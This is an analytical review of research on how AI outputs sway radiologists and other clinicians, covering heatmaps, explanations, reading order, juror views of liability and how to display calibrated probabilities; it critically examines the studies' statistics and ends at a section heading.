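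The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read the result aloud. They believed that each session tested a different AI program, but a radiologist on the research team had chosen the outputs, which were the same every time. Four patients with cancer were labelled "Normal", eight healthy patients were labelled "Abnormal", and the other 78 labels were correct. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis covers only five, because one did not fully believe the cover story.

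In one session the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. In the last session the results stayed on file, and a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal". The table shows the error rates on the 12 wrongly labelled cases.

| | No AI | Label, kept on file | Label, deleted | Label and box, kept on file |
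|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers (4 wrongly cleared patients) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Needless scans (8 wrongly flagged patients) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

The radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared in the session with boxes than in the session with only the label on file (p = 0.04). This is puzzling, because boxes appeared only on images labelled "Abnormal". The AI had labelled these four cancers "Normal", so their X-rays looked the same in both sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other images saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for images that the AI had called normal.

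Practice is another possible explanation. The box session always came last, so that the boxes would not reveal where the findings were before the other sessions, and by then the radiologists were reading each X-ray for the fourth time. The result is also based on only 20 readings per session (five radiologists each reading four cancers), so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings.

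For the eight healthy patients, radiologists could have caught the AI's mistake by seeing that the box surrounded normal tissue. But needless scans fell only from 86.0% to 80.5%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The benefit was clearer in the cases where the box could not show the error.

Deleting the AI results lowered needless scans by the same amount, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Three radiologists started with the AI results kept and two started with them deleted, so practice is a less likely explanation here. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when the disagreement is recorded. This fits with Kim's aneurysm study, where two radiologists felt compelled to follow up AI findings for legal reasons. However, Bernstein's radiologists knew they faced no real lawsuits, and the difference comes to about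 two of 40 readings.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

In 2026, Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his colleagues found a larger benefit from heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in three phases: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heatmaps (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*). Two of the radiologists had little experience, two a moderate amount and two a lot. The AI recommended categories similar to those in BI-RADS, and the researchers moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

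When radiologists saw the altered recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first reading towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%) without heatmaps and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with them. The rate fell most among the least experienced readers, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the recommendation came first. The most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases.

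The fixed order of the phases could explain part of this fall. By the time the heatmaps appeared, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and completed a phase in which three in ten AI recommendations were wrong. They may have become more sceptical of the AI, or surer of their own view of the difficult images. The breaks of at least a month between sessions would help them forget individual mammograms, but not necessarily what they had learned about the AI. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the order of their conditions.

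Greater scepticism should also lead people to reject more correct advice. On the unaltered cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with AI and heatmaps and 86.2% without AI, so they did not reject the AI's advice indiscriminately. To find out whether the heatmaps led them to reject any correct advice, one would have to compare the 90.1% with their accuracy on the same cases with AI but no heatmaps.

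The size of the effect is also uncertain. When a wrong recommendation came first, people followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. These counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38, where 1 would mean no effect, but the study's adjusted odds ratio is 0.56. Applied to the starting rate of 36.1%, the adjusted ratio would mean a fall to about 24% instead of 17.8%.

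The adjusted figure comes from a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some readers or images producing more errors than others. This adjustment is unlikely to explain why the effect is milder, because it usually moves an odds ratio further from 1. Differences in experience cannot explain it either, since the same six people took part in every phase.

The adjusted odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.71, which is proportionally about half as wide as the interval of about 0.23 to 0.62 that the raw counts would give. Comparing the same readers on the same images can narrow an interval, but it should not weaken the effect. The model may therefore have included more readings than these 360, used a different definition of bias, or adjusted for something that changed between phases, such as reading time. The apparent halving of bias is the more favourable of the two estimates.

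The heatmaps may also have seemed more helpful than they would be in practice, because the researchers created errors by changing the recommended category, not the image. If the heatmap still came from the AI's original analysis, it could contradict the new category. For example, a radiologist might have seen a bright patch over a tumour next to a recommendation of "probably benign". When an AI makes a real mistake, the same faulty analysis usually produces both the recommendation and the heatmap, so they are more likely to agree.

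### Explanations that did not expose errors

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. A local explanation was a box on the patient's own X-ray, and a global explanation showed example X-rays of the suggested diagnosis. To make the simulated AI realistic, the researchers drew more precise boxes (RSNA, *AI influences diagnostic decisions*) and chose more typical examples when its stated confidence was high.

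| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy with local explanations | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Physicians' accuracy with global explanations | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Compared with the examples, the boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the boxes give better overall accuracy when 7.5*p* > 2.5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one quarter. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would choose the boxes, although its physicians would be wrong in about three-quarters of the cases the AI got wrong.

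The physicians also sided with or against the AI's advice more quickly when it came with local explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and Mahmood call this quickness "simple trust". But the type of explanation made no significant difference to how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the AI, so they seem to have been unaware of its influence.

In these chest X-ray cases, a physician had to know what the disease looks like to recognise a misplaced box. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heatmaps that should have made the AI's mistakes more obvious. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive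 pulmonary disease. The AI's explanations were heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians, chosen at random, received these with the AI's predictions and the other 231 did not.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that the clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but this did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

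To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies over bone rather than the lungs, know that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, and infer that the model has learned a shortcut. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants were generalists in hospital medicine, and radiologists might have found the misplaced colour easier to spot.

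People with less training in reading images often gain more from correct markings. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, AI annotations significantly improved how internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays, while radiologists improved only slightly. As with the residents in Kim's study, the readers who benefit most from an explanation may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

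### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or an LLM's written explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
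|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When a student had disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, 33.7% of answers were right before the explanation and 33.7% after it. These results show no sign that the explanation helped students catch the AI's mistakes, though an experiment with 27 people could easily miss a small benefit.

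In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to study how people check advice that comes with an explanation. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses at a hospital considered an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off. They saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

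The participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same. But with explanations, they spent a median of 63.5% of their viewing time on the shift plan, down from 71.2% without them, and 23.7% on the advice, up from 18.8%. Most of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful, although three participants did not notice them.

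Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced some of the participants' own checking and served as a "reassurance cue". They compare these explanations to "placebic" ones, which increase trust regardless of their content. The eye-tracking data are only weak evidence for this conclusion. Extra text takes time to read, so the plan's share of viewing time would fall even if participants checked it as thoroughly as before, and the researchers found no reliable change in the absolute time spent on the plan. The number of accepted suggestions also does not show whether participants accepted the right ones.

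Still, managers could hardly have spotted a bad suggestion from these explanations. The software picked each change to reduce staffing problems and rule violations, and the explanation showed which problem the change would reduce most. If the AI had overestimated how many nurses a shift would need, it could suggest adding a nurse and explain that this would reduce understaffing. A manager would have to check the forecast or the ward itself to find the mistake.

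Cîrlig and colleagues suggest that the radiology residents in their study may have experienced a similar "passive reassurance" when they kept a rating but became more confident in it because of the AI.

### When an explanation can reveal a mistake

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and its explanations look convincing 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A convincing explanation then raises the probability that the AI is right only from 90% to 91%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to 82%, so there is little reason to treat the two differently. If explanations looked convincing in only 30% of the wrong cases, an unconvincing one would lower the probability to 56%, which is a good reason to check the case again.

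The person also has to be able to recognise the difference. The table shows what someone would have had to notice in each experiment.

| Experiment | Added to the AI's answer | What could reveal the error | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, healthy patients | Box | Normal tissue inside the box | Needless scans 86.0% → 80.5%, not significant |
| Bernstein, missed cancers | Boxes on other images only | Nothing on the image | Missed cancers 33.0% → 20.7% |
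| Pesapane | Heatmap | Possible conflict with the altered category | Wrong advice followed 36.1% → 17.8% |
| Prinster | Box instead of examples | No sign of the disease inside the box | Accuracy 26.1% → 23.6% |
| Jabbour | Heatmap | Colour over an irrelevant feature | No recovery from the 11.3-point fall |
| Cohen, visual puzzles in stages | Heatmap or text | A mismatch with the pattern in the puzzle | Accuracy 33.7% before and after |
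| Cohen, logic questions | LLM text | A faulty step in the argument | Errors corrected 27.5% → 47.5% |

On the logic questions, participants could compare each step of the LLM's argument with the text of the question. Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better when they take the same form as the task. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a person first has to translate the words back into shapes. But not all written explanations helped equally. Participants who read human experts' explanations instead of the LLM's corrected only 36.2% of the AI's wrong answers.

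Different explanations can reveal different errors in the same system. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who used several types of explanation for an AI that judged how far a cancer had spread. One type let them check individual lesions but not how the AI had combined the lesions into a stage. A more abstract display sometimes revealed errors in the overall decision, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret. They trusted the explanation closest to their own clinical reasoning the most.

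Explanations are more useful for catching errors if they lower trust when the AI's advice is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness* cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice did this. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, but high trust is not a good test of an explanation.

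Boxes are least useful for cancers that the AI misses, such as those in Taib's study, because the reader has no box to question. A heatmap could still help if the model responded to the tumour too weakly to flag it. Rescaling could make the tumour the brightest part of the map, although it would do the same to a harmless area on a healthy woman's mammogram. If the model does not respond to the tumour at all, that area stays blue and the heatmap draws the reader's attention elsewhere.

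## Should the person judge before seeing the AI's answer?

Besides adding explanations to the AI's output, a hospital or office can change when the output appears. If a radiologist records her own reading first, the AI cannot influence her first look at the image, but it can still lead her to abandon that reading.

### Four orders of work

The simplest order is to show the AI output when the case opens, which radiologists call concurrent reading. People may then accept a wrong prompt, or search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing. In second reading, the person records an answer, sees the AI output, and then keeps or changes the answer. This prevents the AI output from influencing the first answer, but the person may still drop a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, or keep a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected.

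A third option is to show the AI's output only on request. This saves time on clear cases, but someone who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for it.

In the fourth order, the person and the AI answer separately, and only the cases where they disagree get a second review. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested this on photographs of the back of the eye. An AI replaced one of two human readers, and an arbiter settled disagreements. This substantially reduced the human reading work, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings.

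In the worked example, a person gets 85 of 100 cases right and an AI gets 90 right. They disagree in 22 cases and the arbiter reads only those, so 100 cases take 122 human readings, compared with about 225 for two such people and a human arbiter. If the arbiter is also right 85% of the time, the team gets 95.2 cases right. This estimate is optimistic, because disputed cases are probably harder than average. Nobody rechecks the 1.5 cases that the person and the AI both get wrong, and there would be more of these if the two tended to make errors on the same cases.

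Second reading should take longer than concurrent reading, because the person has to go through the AI's prompts after finishing their own search. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, reports that seeing the AI's marks after a first reading added an average of 77.5 seconds per case, while seeing them from the start saved 11.4 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The review also argues that second reading keeps radiologists in practice, since they still interpret every scan themselves.

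Concurrent reading does not reliably save time either. In the chest X-ray pilot in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer when boxes were on the screen from the start. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, a junior radiologist's median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and a senior radiologist's rose from 89 to 103. Someone has to examine and dismiss the false marks whether they appear at the start or later.

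### Making people think first

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they see or accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such designs in an online experiment with 199 US adults. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. In a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

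Some participants had no AI, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image, depending on the design. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed a wrong suggestion.

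| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points, a little under half of what participants lost by seeing its suggestion at once. Yet overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those from about 72% to 67%.

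The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a button or a short wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. The average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.91 when the suggestion appeared at once and 3.72 with forcing. Willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but not the task more difficult.

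The conclusion rests mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI are likely to follow its mistakes whatever the design, so the correlation may reflect differences between people as much as differences between designs.

The evidence of dislike is clearer among the half of participants who most enjoyed mental effort, according to a short questionnaire. They rated the forcing designs significantly lower on trust (3.56 against 3.89) and willingness to use them (3.44 against 3.75), while the other half showed no significant difference on either. The participants who enjoyed mental effort more also benefited more from these designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. In the other half, it rose from 3% to 6%, which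 could be due to chance.

### Radiologists who answered first

Professionals may treat an AI's advice differently than people answering questions about meals do. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when people see the AI's output. They recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-health company Mars, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight gave provisional answers before seeing it and could then revise them. The AI estimated the likelihood of each finding, and a red triangle marked any finding it rated at 60% or more.

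This threshold helps isolate the effect of the triangle. Scores of 59% and 61% reflect almost the same evidence, but only the second gets a triangle. The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle therefore influenced both groups, but it had about twice as much effect on those who saw it from the start.

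The difference came mostly from less urgent findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately reported 76% of the non-critical findings that it flagged, compared with 65% of those who gave their own answer first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI output, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. In 47 of these revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it had not flagged. They had some reason to be sceptical, because only 52% of the AI's flags were correct. But the AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 90% for these radiologists and 91% for those who saw its output at once.

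These accuracy figures measure agreement with the majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists on what each X-ray showed, and the researchers deliberately chose X-rays that divided those voters. Fogliato and colleagues therefore also analyzed the types of finding on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was right about these, accuracy was 96% with its output shown at once and 94% after a first answer. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% with its output shown at once and 66% after a first answer. The pattern is the same as in the meal experiment, but with only 19 radiologists, the four-point gain from answering first could easily be due to chance.

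Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups' median times per image were 139 and 152 seconds, and their averages were 189 and 191. But the slowest radiologist took about six times as long as the fastest, so a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

The radiologists nevertheless felt that answering first was slower. Those who answered first rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also found its advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though that difference was not statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people resent having to reopen an analysis they have just finished.

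Seeing the AI's answer immediately also had an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. When radiologists who saw it immediately reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% among those who answered before seeing it. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some radiologists took the missing flag as a reason to check further.

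### How often people abandon a first answer

Other studies have found that people change their first answers much more often. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed patients for voice box disease, first alone and then in a later round with an AI that analysed the patient's voice. The task did not involve imaging, but the study shows how each answer changed after the clinician saw the AI's.

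| | AI right (536 assessments) | AI wrong (264 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 94 | 5 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15 | 28 |

The changes added 56 correct answers in 800 assessments, a gain of seven percentage points. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 429 assessments and switched to its answer in 35.2% of them. The rate was 44.8% among less experienced clinicians.

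The AI evidently did not cause all the changes, because in 15 assessments a clinician abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) identifies a similar problem in data from radiologists who read chest X-rays. Some of them first saw the AI's output during a second review of the same patients, so their results combine the effect of the AI with that of a second look.

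Pesapane's mammography experiment also suggests that recording a first answer gives limited protection. Radiologists followed altered recommendations almost as often after a correct first reading as when they saw the recommendation first.

Radiologists may not expect to be so easily influenced. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI to look for bleeding inside the skull. Only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 agreed that they trusted it when it matched. These answers don't show how much the radiologists relied on the AI.

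The benefit of answering first depends partly on how often the AI is right. In the meal experiment, making people answer first raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. For the findings on which veterinary radiologists usually agree, the threshold is about 67%. Both are rough estimates, but most AI systems that a hospital would consider buying are right more often than that.

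Overall accuracy, however, gives every error the same weight, whereas a cancer screening department might reasonably accept several needless recalls to avoid one missed cancer. A recorded first reading could be most useful in screening, because a radiologist who has already noted a tumour would have to delete it to agree with an AI that found nothing. The veterinary radiologists rarely deleted findings in that situation. But radiologists might find it harder to keep a finding in screening, where an AI's negative result is almost always correct.

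### What jurors think of disagreeing with an AI

A radiologist who overrides an AI also has to consider how a court would judge the decision. In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

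| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had caught. In *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggested to Brown University that people often think AI gets everything right. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case, but only some of it in the cancer case.

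Disclosing the AI's error rates makes overriding a flag look more reasonable, which could reduce unnecessary follow-up. But jurors who knew that negative results were rarely wrong were also more lenient towards radiologists who had agreed with a wrong one. Radiologists who expect this leniency have less reason to search carefully when the AI flags nothing, which is when they are already prone to miss cancers.

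The same team then tested reading order in a study published in Nature Health in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the case given to 282 mock jurors, in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Some jurors read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after the AI flagged it. Others read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

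According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier study when no AI was involved. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion or for looking twice. Testing a version where the radiologist looks twice with the AI's result on screen from the start would show which mattered.

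Written cases leave out the expert witnesses and jury discussions of a trial, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Some countries do not use juries for these decisions. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that the American pattern may not apply where court-appointed experts determine liability.

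### Does fear of blame make readers defer?

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on file. If a radiologist there overrides a correct flag, a patient's lawyer could use the record as evidence. Baird told The Brown Daily Herald, in *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023), that being right in 100 earlier disagreements would not help, because "that one time is now in the patient's file".

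Fear of being sued for missing a disease should make radiologists more willing to follow an AI flag, but it gives them no reason to follow a wrong negative result. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, needless scans and missed cancers were both slightly more common when the AI results stayed on file, so legal fear could explain at most part of the difference. Neither mock-jury study measured how radiologists read scans, so it is still a plausible guess that legal fear affects their decisions.

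Bernstein told AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that practices must weigh the extra time for two readings against the lower legal risk. But the legal benefit does not depend on a better diagnosis. In the jurors' case, the radiologist missed the bleed on both readings, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. A department could reduce its legal risk by requiring a first reading even if its radiologists then only glanced at the AI output, as the veterinary radiologists often did.

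## How should an AI show how sure it is?

A radiologist who has recorded her reading and then sees a conflicting AI output has to decide whether to change her mind. The decision is easier if she knows how often the AI is right when it gives that kind of answer. Many AI models calculate a score that could convey this, but the screen may show it as a colour, a bare label or a paragraph of text.

### What a calibrated score means

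An AI's scores are calibrated if they match how often the finding is present. Of 100 cases that a calibrated AI scores at 80%, about 80 have the finding, and of 100 it scores at 5%, about five do. The AI is most sure of its answer when the score is near 0% or 100%. At 5%, "no finding" has a 95% chance of being right, while at 50% either answer is equally likely to be right.

A score that looks like a percentage is not always a probability. The software in the NHS study scored regions from 0 to 100, but a score of 35 means a 35% chance of cancer only if about 35 in 100 regions with that score turn out to be cancers.

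Calibration also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. Suppose an AI is calibrated on a test set in which half the women have cancer, and it scores a mammogram at 80%. The image has raised the odds of cancer from 1:1 to 4:1. In a screening programme where six in 1,000 women have cancer, the same evidence would raise the odds from 6:994 to 24:994, a probability of about 2.4%. An AI that gave every woman in that programme a score of 0.6% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding cancers.

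The table shows how two scores might look in four formats. The category names come from the answer scale that radiologists used in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

| Format | Score of 55% | Score of 95% | What the format hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "55%" | "95%" | Whether the score is calibrated for these patients |
| Category | "Possible" | "Highly likely" | Differences within a category |
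| Label | "Abnormal" | "Abnormal" | How far the score is above the threshold |
| Prose | "The opacity suggests pneumonia" | "The opacity suggests pneumonia" | The score itself, unless the text includes it |

An interface that uses categories to show certainty needs a key giving the range each one covers. On this scale "highly unlikely" means below 10% and "very unlikely" means 10% to 30%, an order few people would guess. "Unlikely" goes up to 50%. A doctor might well order more tests for a patient with a 45% chance of cancer, but might not if the screen showed only the word "unlikely". Traffic-light colours also need a key, although there are fewer categories to explain.

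### The threshold behind a label

To produce a yes-or-no label, the software compares the score with a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If *p* is the probability of disease, flagging the patient is the better choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative.

If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is at odds of 1:9, or 10%.

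Suppose a calibrated AI scores 100 patients at 80%, 200 at 30% and 700 at 2%. Then 80, 60 and 14 of them have the disease.

| Threshold | Patients flagged | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 74 | 20 |
| 20% | 300 | 14 | 160 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 846 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% finds 60 more sick patients and adds 140 false alarms, or 2.3 for each extra patient found. Lowering it further, to 1%, adds 49 false alarms for each extra patient found.

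A reader who sees only the label has to accept the trade-off that the vendor or hospital chose. If the threshold is 20%, a patient with an 80% chance of disease gets the same flag as a patient with a 30% chance, so the reader cannot use the AI's output to tell them apart. The label also makes small differences look large, as the red triangle did in the veterinary experiment.

A probability avoids both problems, but the reader then has to weigh the two kinds of error herself and combine the number with what she sees in the image.

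### Radiologists who saw probabilities

In a study first released in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues tested how well professionals do this. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding on a slider and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: lung opacities, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

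The researchers used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of four conditions. They read each patient only once, so they could not remember an earlier reading. In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare the same radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without AI.

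Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The results held up under several other ways of setting this standard.

The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a finding above patients without it. An ideal combination of the AI's score and a radiologist's judgement would have beaten 86% of them. Yet showing radiologists the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI had never been given, did improve it, bringing their own probability estimates 4% closer to the expert standard.

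When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But on average, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI put the probability of a finding close to zero, and fell when the AI's probability was in the middle of the scale. Similarly, radiologists who had been unsure on their own became more accurate with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was there became less accurate.

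Extra information should never make a perfect reasoner's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the information wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues find two errors: giving the AI's information too little weight compared with one's own, which they call automation neglect, and counting the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call the second error correlation neglect, because people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information although both are based on shared evidence.

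Suppose 20% of patients have an opacity, which is odds of 1:4. A radiologist sees a hazy patch that multiplies the odds by four, so she puts the probability at 50%. The AI also shows 50%, based on the same patch. Since its output adds no new evidence, she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

Both errors can occur at once. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a person's final odds are roughly

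own odds × *L*^*b*,

where *L* is the factor by which the person thinks the AI's output should change the odds, and *b* is the weight they give it. Full weight is *b* = 1, and automation neglect is a lower value. If the radiologist counts the patch twice but gives the AI half weight, she multiplies the odds by √4 = 2 and arrives at 67%. She has given the AI too little weight and has still moved too far. If the AI had instead found equally strong evidence that she had overlooked, the right answer would have been 80%, and 67% would be too low.

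Automation neglect alone cannot make decisions worse than they would be without AI. The person adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes should have changed. Double counting, however, can push a person past the right answer and over the threshold for action, which may be why the middling scores did harm. When few patients have a condition, a score of 50% is a strong warning, and it can alarm a radiologist who has already seen and sensibly dismissed the same shadow.

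*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) suggests another reason for the result: probabilities take effort to process, and people under time pressure fall back on rough rules. Replacing the number with words is unlikely to solve the problem, even though this explanation implies that a simpler display should help. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received a qualitative recommendation without a precise probability, and they also gave the AI too little weight.

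A hospital could hide an AI's uncertain predictions if those are the ones causing harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw all of an AI's predictions with clinicians whose AI withheld some of them. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. False negatives may have increased because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, as mammogram readers seem to do with a missing mark.

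### Which cases to give to whom

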